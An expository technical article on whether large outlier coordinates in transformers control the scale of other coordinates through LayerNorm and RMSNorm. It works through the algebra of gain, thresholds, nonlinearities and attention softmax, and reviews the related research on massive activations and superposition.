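# Large outlier coordinates as gain control in LayerNorm and RMSNorm

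## Normalisation layers, outlier coordinates and the idea of gain control

A transformer is a neural network that represents each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) as a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers, and revises that vector in a series of blocks. Attention blocks bring in information from other tokens, while feed-forward blocks work on each token separately. Each block is accompanied by a normalisation layer, which divides the vector by a measure of its size. Trained transformers also tend to develop outlier coordinates, a few entries far larger than the typical entry of the same vector. A vector's size depends mostly on its largest entries, so changing an outlier coordinate changes the divisor and therefore rescales every other entry. According to the gain-control hypothesis, trained networks rely on this effect, using one large entry to control the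 scale of the rest.

### The residual stream and the normalisation formulas

The running vector of a token is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Because blocks only add to this vector, whatever one block adds stays until a later block adds its negative, and a large number that enters early can persist through most of the network's depth.

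Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the older of the two normalisation layers in common use. For a vector x with d entries, LayerNorm computes

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β, with μ = (1/d) Σ xₖ and σ² = (1/d) Σ (xₖ − μ)².

The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The scale γ and the bias β are learned vectors with one number for each channel, where a channel is a fixed position in every token's vector. The mean μ and the standard deviation σ are computed from the token's own vector and used for all its channels, so a huge value in one channel affects how the others are normalised. Batch normalisation, the earlier method that Ba and colleagues were adapting, avoids this by computing a separate mean and standard deviation for each unit across many training examples.

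Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the subtraction of the mean:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x/RMS(x), with RMS(x) = √((1/d) Σ xₖ²).

Zhang and Sennrich, who introduced RMSNorm, suspected that LayerNorm's benefit came mainly from rescaling and that recentring contributed little. Their RMSNorm models performed about as well as LayerNorm models and ran 7% to 64% faster. LayerNorm and RMSNorm divide by the same number whenever the entries of the input x average to zero. The usual modern form of RMSNorm also omits the learned offset β, and the Llama family of language models uses this form throughout.

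The denominator is the number the layer divides by, σ or RMS(x). The gain is the factor by which this division multiplies the ordinary coordinates, meaning all the entries that are not outliers. The original LayerNorm and RMSNorm papers instead use "gain" for γ. Training fixes a value of γ for each channel, whereas the gain defined here is the same for every channel and changes from token to token. The parameter γ also cannot change the denominator of its own layer, because it acts only after the division.

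Zhang and Sennrich point out that multiplying the whole vector by a constant doesn't change the output, because the denominator is multiplied by the same constant. Enlarging a single entry, however, shrinks the others in the output. With γ set to 1, RMSNorm leaves the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged but turns (1, 1, 1, 7) into roughly (0.28, 0.28, 0.28, 1.94). *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) gives a general geometric reason, which is that the output of RMSNorm always lies on an ellipsoid whose shape depends only on γ. When γ is 1 everywhere, the squared entries of the output always add up to d, so a larger share for one coordinate leaves less for the others.

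The learned scale γ still matters to the hypothesis. If γ is close to zero in the outlier's channel, the outlier counts in full towards the denominator but almost disappears from the output. Its main effect on the next block is then to shrink the other coordinates, as we would expect from a pure gain control. In most transformers a linear map directly follows the normalisation layer, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, note that one can multiply γ into the weights of that map without changing what the network computes. A small γ therefore has the same effect as small weights on the outlier's channel.

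The position of the layer is the remaining design choice. Writing F for an attention or feed-forward block and Norm for either kind of normalisation, the two basic layouts are

pre-norm: x ← x + F(Norm(x))

post-norm: x ← Norm(x + F(x)).

The original transformer and the language model BERT used post-norm. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, compared the two layouts and showed that pre-norm models train without the learning-rate warm-up that post-norm models need. A pre-norm model has an additional normalisation layer just before it makes its prediction. Pre-norm divides a copy of the stream, so the outlier stays in the stream at full size and enters the next block's denominator. Post-norm rescales the stream itself, including the outlier, which changes how outliers can build up with depth.

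### Massive activations and fixed-channel outliers

Researchers have used "outlier" for both massive activations and fixed-channel outliers, which should be distinguished. Massive activations appear at only a few tokens, usually the first token of the text or a delimiter. Fixed-channel outliers are large in the same channel for most tokens, whatever the text.

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of massive activations in Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open language model from Alibaba, where channels 1806 and 1423 exceed 1,000 at the first token. Sun and colleagues found that in several Llama and Qwen models, one or two early feed-forward blocks write such values into a handful of channels, which spike together in nearly fixed proportions. Later blocks add almost nothing to those channels until, close to the output, one or a few blocks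 write values of similar size and opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks, block 14 writes the large values and blocks 70 and 72 write the opposing ones.

The best example of the fixed-channel outlier is in Qwen3-Next, a related model whose attention blocks contain an extra gate. Qiu and colleagues found no prominent massive activations in it, and no value in its residual stream exceeded 38.5. Yet channel 1572 was larger than every other channel across tokens. They call this pattern a residual sink, by analogy with the attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention whatever its content. One channel can show both patterns, as channel 1423 of Qwen3-235B-A22B does. It is massive at the first token and persistently large at most of the others. But in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, which has a trained substitute for attention sinks built into its attention, they saw no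 massive activations on real tokens, while the fixed-channel outliers remained. These models differ in many other respects, so the comparison is only suggestive about causes.

The difference matters for gain control because a normalisation layer computes its denominator separately for each token. A value of 1,000 at the first token shrinks that token's ordinary coordinates but does not change the denominators of other tokens. After normalisation, little is left of the first token's vector except the spike channels. Sun and colleagues show that the result is nearly the same for any text, so later attention blocks can use it as a constant. This gain effect is strong, but it hardly regulates scale across the whole text. A fixed-channel outlier enters the denominator of nearly every token, so it is the more plausible candidate for gain control, even though its values may be far smaller. Whether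 a value such as 38.5 is large enough to matter depends on the size and number of the ordinary coordinates.

### What interference is

In a more ambitious version of the gain-control hypothesis, the gain control serves to suppress noise. This noise comes from the way networks seem to store information. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) treat a feature, some property of the input such as "this text is French", as a direction in activation space. The feature's strength is how far the activation vector extends in that direction. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. A network that uses nearly perpendicular directions can hold many more features than it has channels, which is called superposition. In small networks trained on synthetic data,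 Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition occurs when features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active.

Features interfere with each other when their directions are not orthogonal, as an example with two features in a plane shows. Feature A points in the direction (1, 0), and feature B points 75 degrees away, in the direction (0.26, 0.97). A later layer reads A by taking the dot product of the activation vector with A's direction. If B is active with strength 1 and A is absent, the result is 0.26 instead of 0. If both are active with strength 1, the result is 1.26 instead of 1. The extra 0.26 is the interference of B with A. With thousands of features, there are many small contributions like this, some positive and some negative.

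A nonlinear step can remove some of this interference. If the next layer subtracts 0.3 from the read-out and sets negative results to zero, a stray 0.26 becomes 0 and a genuine 1 becomes 0.7. Elhage and colleagues give this kind of filtering, together with sparsity, as the reason superposition can be useful at all.

There is good reason to expect crowding in the residual stream of a real transformer, because a feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The 2021 paper on transformer circuits observes that layer 25 of a 50-layer model therefore sits between two sets of neurons, each with about a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. This argument is about capacity and does not measure interference, but it explains why people looked for mechanisms that might limit interference.

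### Where the gain-control idea came from

An early example comes from StyleGAN, NVIDIA's image generator, whose realistic pictures often contained a blob resembling a water droplet. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) found the blob in the network's internal activations even when it wasn't visible in the finished picture. It began at a resolution of about 64×64, appeared in every feature map (the grid of numbers that one channel holds across the image) and grew stronger at higher resolutions.

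They traced it to the generator's normalisation step, which standardises each feature map separately and can thereby erase the maps' relative strengths. They hypothesised that a tall, localised spike dominates the map's statistics, so its height determines how strong the rest of the map is after normalisation. This would allow information about signal strength to survive the step.

Two observations support this. The droplets vanished when Karras and colleagues removed the normalisation. They also vanished when the team replaced it with a method that rescales the network's weights using expected rather than actual activation statistics, so that a spike cannot influence the scaling. Image quality hardly changed with this replacement, as the usual error score on a standard set of face photographs went from 4.40 to 4.39. These results tie the droplets to the normalisation but do not show that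 the rest of the generator relied on them.

The other observation comes closer to showing that. In perhaps 0.1% of images the droplet failed to form, and those images were badly corrupted. In the example that Karras and colleagues illustrate, the droplet is missing at 128×128, so the facial features are too strong after normalisation. The signal then overshoots at 256×256, and several spurious droplets form at higher resolutions. This is what we would expect if later layers had come to depend on a gain that the spike normally sets. But the evidence is only observational, since nobody deleted the droplet from a good image and left everything else unchanged.

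StyleGAN pools its statistics over the positions within one channel, so the spike is a location in the image, whereas LayerNorm and RMSNorm pool over the channels of one token, so the spike is a channel. The arithmetic is similar. However, Karras and colleagues proposed that the spike in StyleGAN served to preserve information about signal strength, and their explanation did not involve noise.

The noise-suppression version grew out of work on making language models easier to interpret. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried an activation function, SoLU, in which large activations suppress small ones. For example, it turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into about (2, 0, 2, 0). On its own, SoLU reduced performance as much as shrinking the model by 30% to 50%. Adding an extra LayerNorm after it recovered the loss, but the team came to suspect that this worked by letting superposed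 features through despite the suppression. When no large activation is present, LayerNorm's denominator is small, so it scales the suppressed activations back up. When a large activation is present, they stay small. To support this explanation, one team member informally sorted about a thousand text examples for a single neuron, without blinding, and found many more unrelated ones at low activations after the LayerNorm than before it.

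Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023) investigated this suspicion in *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, written at a hackathon run by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation. Their introduction also raised the bolder possibility that transformers may develop outlier dimensions to reduce the noise that superposition creates. These dimensions could suppress noise in contexts prone to interference without changing the stored features.

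Their experiments tested a different idea, the "smearing" hypothesis that features suppressed by SoLU are spread over many neurons and recovered by LayerNorm. In a one-layer SoLU model, they first recorded the LayerNorm scale factor, the inverse of the standard deviation, for different prompts. It rose roughly logarithmically with length for ordinary sentences and for repetitions of the word "ice", but for strings of random words it peaked at around 15 tokens and fell steadily beyond 25. Next they looked for neurons with low activation before the LayerNorm and a large effect on the model's loss after it, first by deleting the smallest 10% of activations and then by repeating the exercise for all activations. They found no cluster of such neurons. A third search, for tokens on which the feed-forward layer as a whole strongly influenced the prediction but no single neuron did, was also inconclusive.

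Bagiński and colleagues reported no compelling evidence for smearing, and warned that they had worked quickly and had not checked the results carefully. They compared mean activations before and after LayerNorm to see whether it amplified certain positions more than others, but LayerNorm sets the mean across neurons to zero before γ and β act, so the ratio is a poor measure of the gain. They did not test noise suppression, since no experiment removed or altered an outlier dimension or measured interference between features. The paper raises a good question, but its results are not evidence either way.

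Qiu and colleagues have since made the general idea more precise under the name outlier-driven rescaling, in which outliers act together with normalisation to rescale the other components. They credit this with stabilising training and make no claim about interference. An outlier might well control the gain without reducing interference relative to the signal, because the division shrinks wanted and unwanted signals by the same factor. Two questions therefore need separate evidence: whether an outlier coordinate sets the gain of the ordinary coordinates in trained transformers, and whether that gain suppresses interference between features.

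## Algebra: how much one large coordinate shrinks the others

The size of the effect follows from the definition of RMSNorm, whatever a network has learned. Take a vector with d entries, where one entry has size M and the other d − 1 have a root mean square of 1. The squares add up to M² + d − 1, so the denominator is

RMS(x) = √((M² + d − 1)/d) = √(1 + (M² − 1)/d).

The division multiplies every ordinary coordinate by the inverse of this number:

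gain = 1/√(1 + (M² − 1)/d).

If M is 1, there is no outlier and the gain is 1. The outlier's square is averaged over d entries, so the gain stays close to 1 until M approaches √d. For M far above √d, the gain is roughly √d/M, so doubling the outlier halves the other coordinates. The table gives values for d = 4096, where √d is 64.

| Outlier M | Gain of the ordinary coordinates | Outlier after division | Outlier's share of the squared length |
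|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 32 | 0.89 | 28.6 | 20% |
| 64 | 0.71 | 45.3 | 50% |
| 200 | 0.30 | 61.0 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.064 | 63.9 | 99.6% |

An entry ten times the typical size is easy to spot on a plot but shrinks the others by only about 1%. The threshold rises with the width of the model. The Llama and Qwen models that Sun and colleagues examined have between 3,584 and 5,120 channels, so √d is between 60 and 72.

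The shrinkage depends on the ratio of the outlier to the ordinary coordinates. If their root mean square is s instead of 1, the shrinkage relative to a vector without an outlier follows the same formula with M/s in place of M. The value of 38.5 in Qwen3-Next is therefore hard to judge by itself. In a vector of 2,048 entries, an outlier of 38.5 would shrink the ordinary coordinates by about a quarter if their root mean square were 1, by half if it were 0.5, and by only 2% if it were 4.

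When there are several outliers, their squares add. Four coordinates of size 32 have almost exactly the same effect as one of size 64, so a model can reach a given gain with several moderately large channels.

### The outlier's share of the vector's length

The result can also be written without d or M. Let r be the size of the outlier divided by the length of the whole vector, so that r² is its share of the squared length. After RMSNorm, the squared entries add up to d. The outlier contributes dr², which leaves d(1 − r²) for the other d − 1 entries, so their root mean square is about √(1 − r²). The outlier must account for three quarters of the squared length to halve the ordinary coordinates, and 99% to reduce them to a tenth.

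The same quantity, r², measures how strongly the outlier controls the gain. The derivative of the logarithm of the gain with respect to the logarithm of M is −r², so making the outlier 1% larger lowers the gain by r² per cent. This reduction is 0.02% for M = 10 in the table, 0.5% for M = 64 and almost 1% for M = 1,000. A network would therefore have to change a coordinate of size 10 by a large factor to alter the gain noticeably.

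In *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions*, Stollenwerk (2025) illustrated the effect by drawing 100 values from a normal distribution with standard deviation 2, then raising the largest value by 5 nine times and applying RMSNorm each time. On a plot of output against input, the ordinary values lie on a straight line through the origin whose slope is the gain, and this line became flatter with each increase. By the formula above, the slope in a typical sample would fall to about a third of its initial value.

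### What LayerNorm adds

LayerNorm subtracts the mean before it divides. If the ordinary coordinates average zero, the outlier alone produces a mean of M/d, and the variance becomes

σ² = (1 − 1/d)(1 + M²/d).

For any realistic d this is almost the same as the squared denominator of RMSNorm, so the gain hardly changes. Unlike RMSNorm, LayerNorm also shifts every ordinary coordinate, because it subtracts M/d before dividing by σ. Once the outlier dominates, σ is close to M/√d, so the shift settles at about 1/√d, in the direction opposite to the outlier's sign.

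With d = 4096 and M = 1,000, division shrinks the ordinary coordinates to a typical size of 0.064. Each also shifts by 0.016, measured after division, which is a quarter of that size. The shift would equal the typical size if M equaled d. Because every ordinary coordinate shifts by the same amount, the differences between them change only by the gain.

Geometry explains why the correction is so small. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) shows that subtracting the mean removes the vector's component along the uniform direction (1, 1, …, 1). The division then rescales the remainder to length √d. A single large coordinate is nearly perpendicular to the uniform direction, so the subtraction removes only 1/d of its squared length. In *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli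 (2024) ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven language models, five with LayerNorm and two with RMSNorm. On average, the hidden vectors in both groups had almost no component along the uniform direction. For these models, the RMSNorm formula should therefore closely approximate LayerNorm's denominator too.

### The ceiling of √d

An outlier's value after RMSNorm and before the learned scale cannot exceed √d, however large the outlier becomes in the residual stream. Sun and colleagues prove this by noting that the normalised outlier is √d times its original size divided by the vector's length, and that no entry can be larger than the length of its vector. In the table, the outlier grows fivefold between M = 200 and M = 1,000, but its normalised value only rises from 61.0 to 63.9. The gain has no positive lower bound, so it keeps falling long after the outlier's normalised value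 has levelled off.

Several large channels share the ceiling in proportion to their sizes. Suppose two channels hold 1,000 and 750 in a vector with d = 4096 and ordinary coordinates of size 1. After division they become about 51.1 and 38.4, and the ordinary coordinates become about 0.05. Doubling both large values changes their outputs by less than 0.1 but cuts the ordinary coordinates to about 0.026. If the ratio between the large channels is the same for every affected token, the normalised vectors converge on the same vector, which has only a few non-zero entries. This is how Sun and colleagues explain the near-constant first-token vector described earlier. In Llama 2 7B, they found that once the early block had written its large values, different spike tokens had almost the same direction, with cosine similarities approaching 1.

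The ceiling does not by itself imply any gain control. Stollenwerk showed this by writing RMSNorm so that one coordinate stands apart from the rest:

yᵢ = √d · xᵢ/√(L² + xᵢ²),

where L is the length of the vector formed by all the other coordinates. Replacing L² with a constant β gives a function that treats each coordinate alone. With β fitted to the simulated outliers, it reproduced their normalised values with an average error below 0.01, on a scale where the ceiling was 10. It compresses a large value almost exactly as RMSNorm does, yet a large value in one channel no longer affects the others. An element-wise replacement can thus keep outliers within bounds and still remove the effect that the gain-control hypothesis describes.

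### What the learned scale can hide

Take the last row of the table again and add a small γ on the outlier's channel:

1. The residual stream holds an outlier of 1,000 and ordinary coordinates of size 1.
2. RMSNorm divides all of them by 15.7, giving 63.9 and 0.064.
3. A γ of 0.004 on the outlier's channel, with γ = 1 elsewhere, turns these into 0.26 and 0.064.

The value 0.004 is the smallest that Qiu and colleagues found on the outlier channel of one of their models. It limits the outlier's output to 64 × 0.004 = 0.26 for d = 4096, and to 0.18 for that model's 2,048 channels. Step 3 reduces the outlier's share of the squared length from 99.6% to 0.4%, although the outlier is still four times as large as a typical ordinary entry. The ordinary coordinates remain sixteen times smaller than they would have been without the outlier, so deleting it from the stream would change the block's input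 mainly by making them larger.

Qiu and colleagues turn this reasoning into a bound. Let γ_max be the largest absolute entry of γ, and suppose that the entry on the outlier's channel is at most ε times γ_max. Then

RMS of the layer's output ≤ γ_max √((1 − r²) + ε²r²).

To prove the bound, we divide the vector by its length, so that its squared entries add up to 1. The outlier contributes r² to this sum and the other entries contribute 1 − r². Applying γ multiplies the outlier's contribution by at most ε²γ_max² and the rest by at most γ_max². Adding the two and taking the square root gives the bound, since RMSNorm sets the overall scale. The printed proof divides by the root mean square where it should divide by the length, but this does not affect the result.

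The small γ is essential. With ε = 1, the bound equals γ_max for every r, because a larger outlier then takes up more of the output without changing its total size. With ε = 0.004 and the outlier of 1,000, the bound falls to 0.064 γ_max. A large outlier with a small γ therefore lets a network shrink the whole input to a block, including what remains of the outlier.

This upper limit may be loose, though it is exact when all the ordinary channels have the same γ. If one of them had a γ of 5 and the rest were near 1, the limit could be almost five times the true value. A falling upper limit also doesn't prove that the output shrinks for every pair of tokens, since the token with the larger outlier might have more of its remaining length in channels with a large γ. The gain formula avoids both problems, but it describes only the ordinary coordinates before γ is applied, not the total output.

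### What the learned scale cannot undo

A γ above 1 amplifies its channel by a fixed factor, which the next weight matrix can absorb. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024), a method for shrinking trained language models, merges γ into that matrix before removing any weights, and the merger leaves the network's output unchanged. In post-norm models, the normalised vector also continues along the residual path, so γ must still be applied there. *Outlier Suppression* (2022), a method for running transformers at low numerical precision, keeps a separate copy of γ on that path when it moves γ into the weights.

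Such a fixed factor can cancel the outlier's effect only if the gain is the same for every token. If the outlier were 200 and the ordinary coordinates had size 1 at every token, a γ of 3.3 on the ordinary channels would restore them exactly, and the outlier would have no effect that γ alone could not produce. But if the outlier were 64 at some tokens and 200 at the rest, the same γ would make the ordinary coordinates 2.3 times too large wherever the outlier was 64, and no single γ could correct both groups.

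Gupta and colleagues compare LayerNorm with batch normalisation. Batch normalisation uses the same statistics across examples, so its learned scale and offset can reverse the normalisation if that is useful. LayerNorm computes a new pair of statistics for every token, so its 2d learned scale and offset values, which are fixed, cannot reverse the normalisation for all tokens.

An outlier can matter even if its size is the same at every token. Suppose the outlier is 1,000 at two tokens, and the ordinary coordinates have size 1 at one token and size 2 at the other. Without the outlier, RMSNorm would bring both to size 1 and erase the difference. With it, the denominator is nearly the same for both tokens, so the ordinary coordinates come out at 0.064 and 0.127. A γ of about 16 then restores them to nearly 1 and 2. The constant outlier in effect switches off normalisation for the other coordinates,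 a role similar to the one Karras and colleagues proposed for the droplets in StyleGAN.

The outlier is redundant only if it grows and shrinks in proportion to the ordinary coordinates, so that r stays constant. To check this in a trained model, we would need to know how both the outlier and the ordinary coordinates vary across tokens, not just the outlier's average size.

A scale applied before the division, unlike one applied after it, changes the denominator. Qiu and colleagues added such a scale vector, called PreAffine, to some of their models, and one of its entries reached 7.19. A coordinate of 9 in that channel would count as about 65 in the denominator. The gain can therefore depend on a channel that looks unremarkable in the residual stream.

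### From one coordinate to any direction

Nothing in the derivation requires the large component to sit in a single channel. Write the vector as x = a·u + z, where u is any fixed direction of length 1 and z is perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras the squared length is a² + |z|², so

RMSNorm(x) = √d (a·u + z)/√(a² + |z|²)

before γ. A large a shrinks z in just the way that a large coordinate shrinks the others, with r now equal to |a| divided by the length of x.

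A component of this kind could be missing from a list of outlier coordinates. With d = 4096, a component of length 64 spread evenly across the channels adds only 1 or −1 to each entry. If z has a root mean square of 1, the component still reduces that to 0.71, as a single coordinate of 64 does. Measuring only large coordinates can therefore miss part of the effect.

RMSNorm treats all directions alike. Ashkboos and colleagues prove that rotating a vector, normalising it and rotating it back gives the same result as normalising it directly, because a rotation leaves the length unchanged. *KroQuant* (2026) checks this numerically with a random rotation. The two results differed by at most 0.0000017 for RMSNorm, which is rounding error, and by up to 0.92 for LayerNorm.

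LayerNorm is not symmetric under rotation, because it subtracts the mean. This removes any component along (1, 1, …, 1), however large, before the denominator is computed. Components perpendicular to that direction contribute to the denominator as they do in RMSNorm. The learned scale γ also breaks the symmetry, since it acts on each channel separately. It can suppress an outlier that occupies one channel, but suppressing a direction spread across many channels would damage other features in them. The weight matrix after the normalisation could still discard that direction, so a small γ is a convenient way to remove an outlier's direct effect on later computation while keeping its effect on the denominator, but not the only way.

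*Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (Ma, Li and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) reports a case in which the dominant component is a direction and arises outside the residual stream. The paper studies language models that replace most ordinary attention layers with linear attention. A linear-attention head adds information from each token to a fixed-size matrix S, rather than storing every earlier token separately, and reads from S with a query vector q. The result, Sᵀq, is called the read-out and passes through its own RMSNorm.

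The values that a head writes into S have a large component in common, and over many tokens this component builds up along one direction, the head's mean value. Ma and colleagues call the accumulated part the state sink and the remainder the content. A read-out therefore has a sink part b along the mean value and a content part c perpendicular to it. Their lemma, "the sink as a gain", states that without γ and the small constant that prevents division by zero,

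RMSNorm(b + c) = √n (b + c)/√(|b|² + |c|²),

where n is the length of the read-out, 128 in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. When b is much longer than c, the output is close to √n (b + c)/|b|. The sink part then contributes a fixed direction, apart from its sign, and the content arrives divided by the sink's length. The error of this approximation is at most |c|²/(2|b|²) of the output's length. The proof is the same application of Pythagoras as above.

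Across 1,728 heads of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the median ratio of the average length of b to that of c was 2.3, and the ratio exceeded 1 in 82% of the heads. At a ratio of 2.3, the content keeps 40% of the size it would have without the sink. The approximation is off by about 9% at that ratio, so the exact formula is better for a typical head.

Ma and colleagues also removed the sink from the heads' matrices at the end of a prompt, which raised the model's prediction loss by 0.073 nats per token. Replacing the sink with its average over other prompts raised the loss by only 0.002. The model's predictions evidently depend on the sink but very little on its prompt-specific content, though the gain can still vary between tokens through the query. Removing the sink removed both the gain and the fixed output direction, so we cannot attribute the 0.073 increase to the gain alone.

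## Algebra: when a smaller gain removes interference and when it does not

A smaller gain reduces the interference that reaches the next block, but it reduces the signal by the same factor. This is the main objection to the idea that outlier coordinates suppress noise. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a review of the theory, split a linear read-out into three parts:

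vᵢ·h = (vᵢ·wᵢ) fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (vᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + vᵢ·ξ.

Here h is the activation vector, wⱼ is the direction of feature j, fⱼ is its strength, and vᵢ is the direction along which a later layer reads feature i. The first part is the signal, the second is the interference, and the third comes from ξ, the remainder of h that the features don't explain. Multiplying h by a gain g multiplies all three parts by g. If the signal is 1.0 and the interference is 0.5, a gain of 0.5 reduces them to 0.5 and 0.25, so the signal is still twice as large as the interference.

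*Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) describes the enlarged denominator as weakening the contrast between the remaining coordinates. The differences between them do shrink with the gain, but their ratios stay the same.

When a layer reads each feature along the feature's own direction, interference adds to the total squared error. Shrinking the outputs can lower that error, so it helps a linear read-out in this limited sense. Shi and colleagues consider n uncorrelated features of equal variance, spread as evenly as possible over m dimensions. Reading along the features' own directions gives n/m times the error of the best linear read-out, which uses the same directions scaled down by m/n. With twice as many features as dimensions, halving every output therefore halves the error. But the scaling factor is the same for every token, so the next weight matrix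 can supply it without any outlier.

To improve the ratio, a network needs either a nonlinear step that treats large and small inputs differently or different gains for the quantities it compares. The numerical examples below are illustrative calculations, not measurements of trained models.

### A fixed threshold

Suppose the next layer adds a bias of −0.3 to each read-out and sets negative results to zero. The signal is again 1.0 and the interference 0.5. The second column gives the outlier that would produce each gain in a vector of 4,096 coordinates, where the ordinary coordinates have size 1.

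| Gain | Outlier needed | Signal after the threshold | Interference after the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 85 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 111 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 248 | 0 | 0 |

A smaller gain can therefore remove interference, but it also weakens the signal. Halving the gain cuts the leak from 0.2 to zero and the signal's output from 0.7 to 0.2. At a gain of 0.25, the signal's output is also zero.

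For a read-out a and a threshold t,

max(0, g·a − t) = g · max(0, a − t/g).

Lowering the gain therefore has the same effect as raising the threshold from t to t/g and then shrinking the result. A gain of 0.6 corresponds to a threshold of 0.5, which is just high enough to remove the interference. A network could get the same filtering by learning a bias of −0.5 and leaving the gain at 1, so an outlier is useful here only if it changes the threshold from token to token.

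The theory of superposition gives thresholds an important role. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, an active feature i of strength x adds an error of

ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ x + bⱼ)²

to each inactive feature j, weighted by that feature's importance. ReLU is the function that sets negative numbers to zero. Negative overlaps between features therefore cost nothing when only one feature is active, and a negative bias bⱼ makes small positive overlaps harmless too. Putting a gain in front of the overlap would make more of them harmless. Shi and colleagues name the price that also appears in the table, which is that the filter shrinks the genuine values.

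How much the gain can vary depends on how tightly the network packs its features. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a construction that places any number of features evenly around a circle, provided only one is active at a time. It amplifies the read-outs and then subtracts a large bias. With 12 features, the active one gives a read-out of 7.46 and its two neighbours give 6.46, so subtracting 6.46 leaves exactly 1 and 0. If the gain fell by 10%, the active feature's output would drop to 0.25. If it rose by 10%, that output would be 1.75 and each neighbour would leak 0.65. If the gain fell by more than about 13%, even the active feature would give no output. A network that stored features this way would need a steady gain more than a small one.

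There is some evidence that trained models use such thresholds. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the size of each neuron's input weights by its bias in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Large weights together with negative biases were most common in the early layers, as the construction predicts. They call this suggestive, because something other than superposition could produce the same pattern.

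The benefit also depends on which features are active together. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish alternating interference, where feature B is active and A is not, from simultaneous interference, where both are active and B distorts the reading of A. The table covers alternating interference. In the simultaneous case, the read-out is 1.0 when A is active alone and 1.5 when A and B are both active. After the threshold, these become 0.7 and 1.2 at a gain of 1, and 0.2 and 0.45 at a gain of 0.5. The smaller gain therefore removes the alternating interference but increases the simultaneous distortion from 71% to 125% of the correct value. Simultaneous interference matters less for rare, unrelated features, which seldom occur together.

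### Units without a bias

The feed-forward blocks of Llama-style models have no biases. If such a block used ReLU, the gain would pass through the ReLU unchanged, because ReLU(g·a) = g·ReLU(a) for any positive g. Shi and colleagues give an example with three features in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. When one is active with strength t, the read-outs are t, −t/2 and −t/2. ReLU removes the two negative read-outs and recovers the feature exactly for any t, so a smaller gain neither helps nor harms.

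Llama-style models use a smooth relative of ReLU called SiLU, defined as x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and for this function the scale matters. The output at −x, ignoring its sign, is e⁻ˣ times the output at +x. This is 2% for x = 4 but 67% for x = 0.4, so a tenfold smaller gain removes most of the filtering. In the three-feature example, a feature of strength 8 leaks about 1% of its output into each neighbour at a gain of 1, and 29% at a gain of 0.1.

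Near zero, SiLU is almost a straight line with a value of about x/2, so it doesn't filter out interference. The same is true of GELU, another common smooth function, which is about x/2 + 0.4x² near zero. Gurnee and colleagues speculate that GELU's curve in this region allows models to express more complex functions. However, the curved part shrinks with the square of the gain g, while the straight part shrinks only in proportion to g. Llama-style blocks also multiply the SiLU output by a second linear read-out, which adds another factor of g but doesn't restore the filter.

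A network without biases can still obtain a threshold from the outlier itself. Suppose a ReLU unit has a small negative weight, −c, on the outlier's channel, with γ included in c. If the outlier has size M, the unit computes

ReLU(g·(a − cM)) = g·ReLU(a − cM).

With c = 0.005 and M = 64, the threshold cM is 0.32, and inputs of 1.0 and 0.5 give outputs of 0.68 and 0.18 before multiplication by the common factor g. Doubling the outlier to 128 raises the threshold to 0.64, and the outputs become 0.36 and 0. The larger outlier removes the interference through its direct contribution to the unit, not through the change in gain.

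Qiu and colleagues describe a related use of massive activations in attention, in which the activations leave a nearly constant vector after normalisation, and this vector acts as a bias. Deleting an outlier from a trained network could therefore let interference through even if the gain had never filtered any. Only a held-denominator test, which removes the outlier's value but keeps the denominator unchanged, can separate the effect of the bias from that of the gain.

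### Softmax and attention

Attention uses a softmax to turn token scores, called logits, into positive weights that add up to 1. The ratio of two weights is e raised to the difference between their logits. Logits of 4 and 2 give a ratio of e², or about 7.4 to 1. Halving both logits reduces the ratio to e, or about 2.7 to 1. A smaller gain therefore gives the less relevant token a larger share of the weight.

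In a long text, the relevant token can lose much more attention, because many irrelevant tokens share the total. If its logit is 8 and 999 other tokens have a logit of 0, it receives 75% of the attention. Halving the gain lowers its logit to 4 and its share to 5%.

Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, separate the roles of the two vectors that produce a logit. Each attention head computes a query from the token that is looking for information and a key from each token that may supply it. The logit is proportional to

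(length of the query) × (length of the key) × (cosine of the angle between them).

Lengthening a token's query scales up all of that token's logits and sharpens its attention. Lengthening a token's key scales up the logits it receives from every query. Since queries and keys are both computed from normalised copies of the residual stream, an outlier at either token can shorten that token's vector. With a gain of 0.5 on both the query and the keys, the logits of 4 and 2 become 1 and 0.5, and the preference falls to 1.6 to 1.

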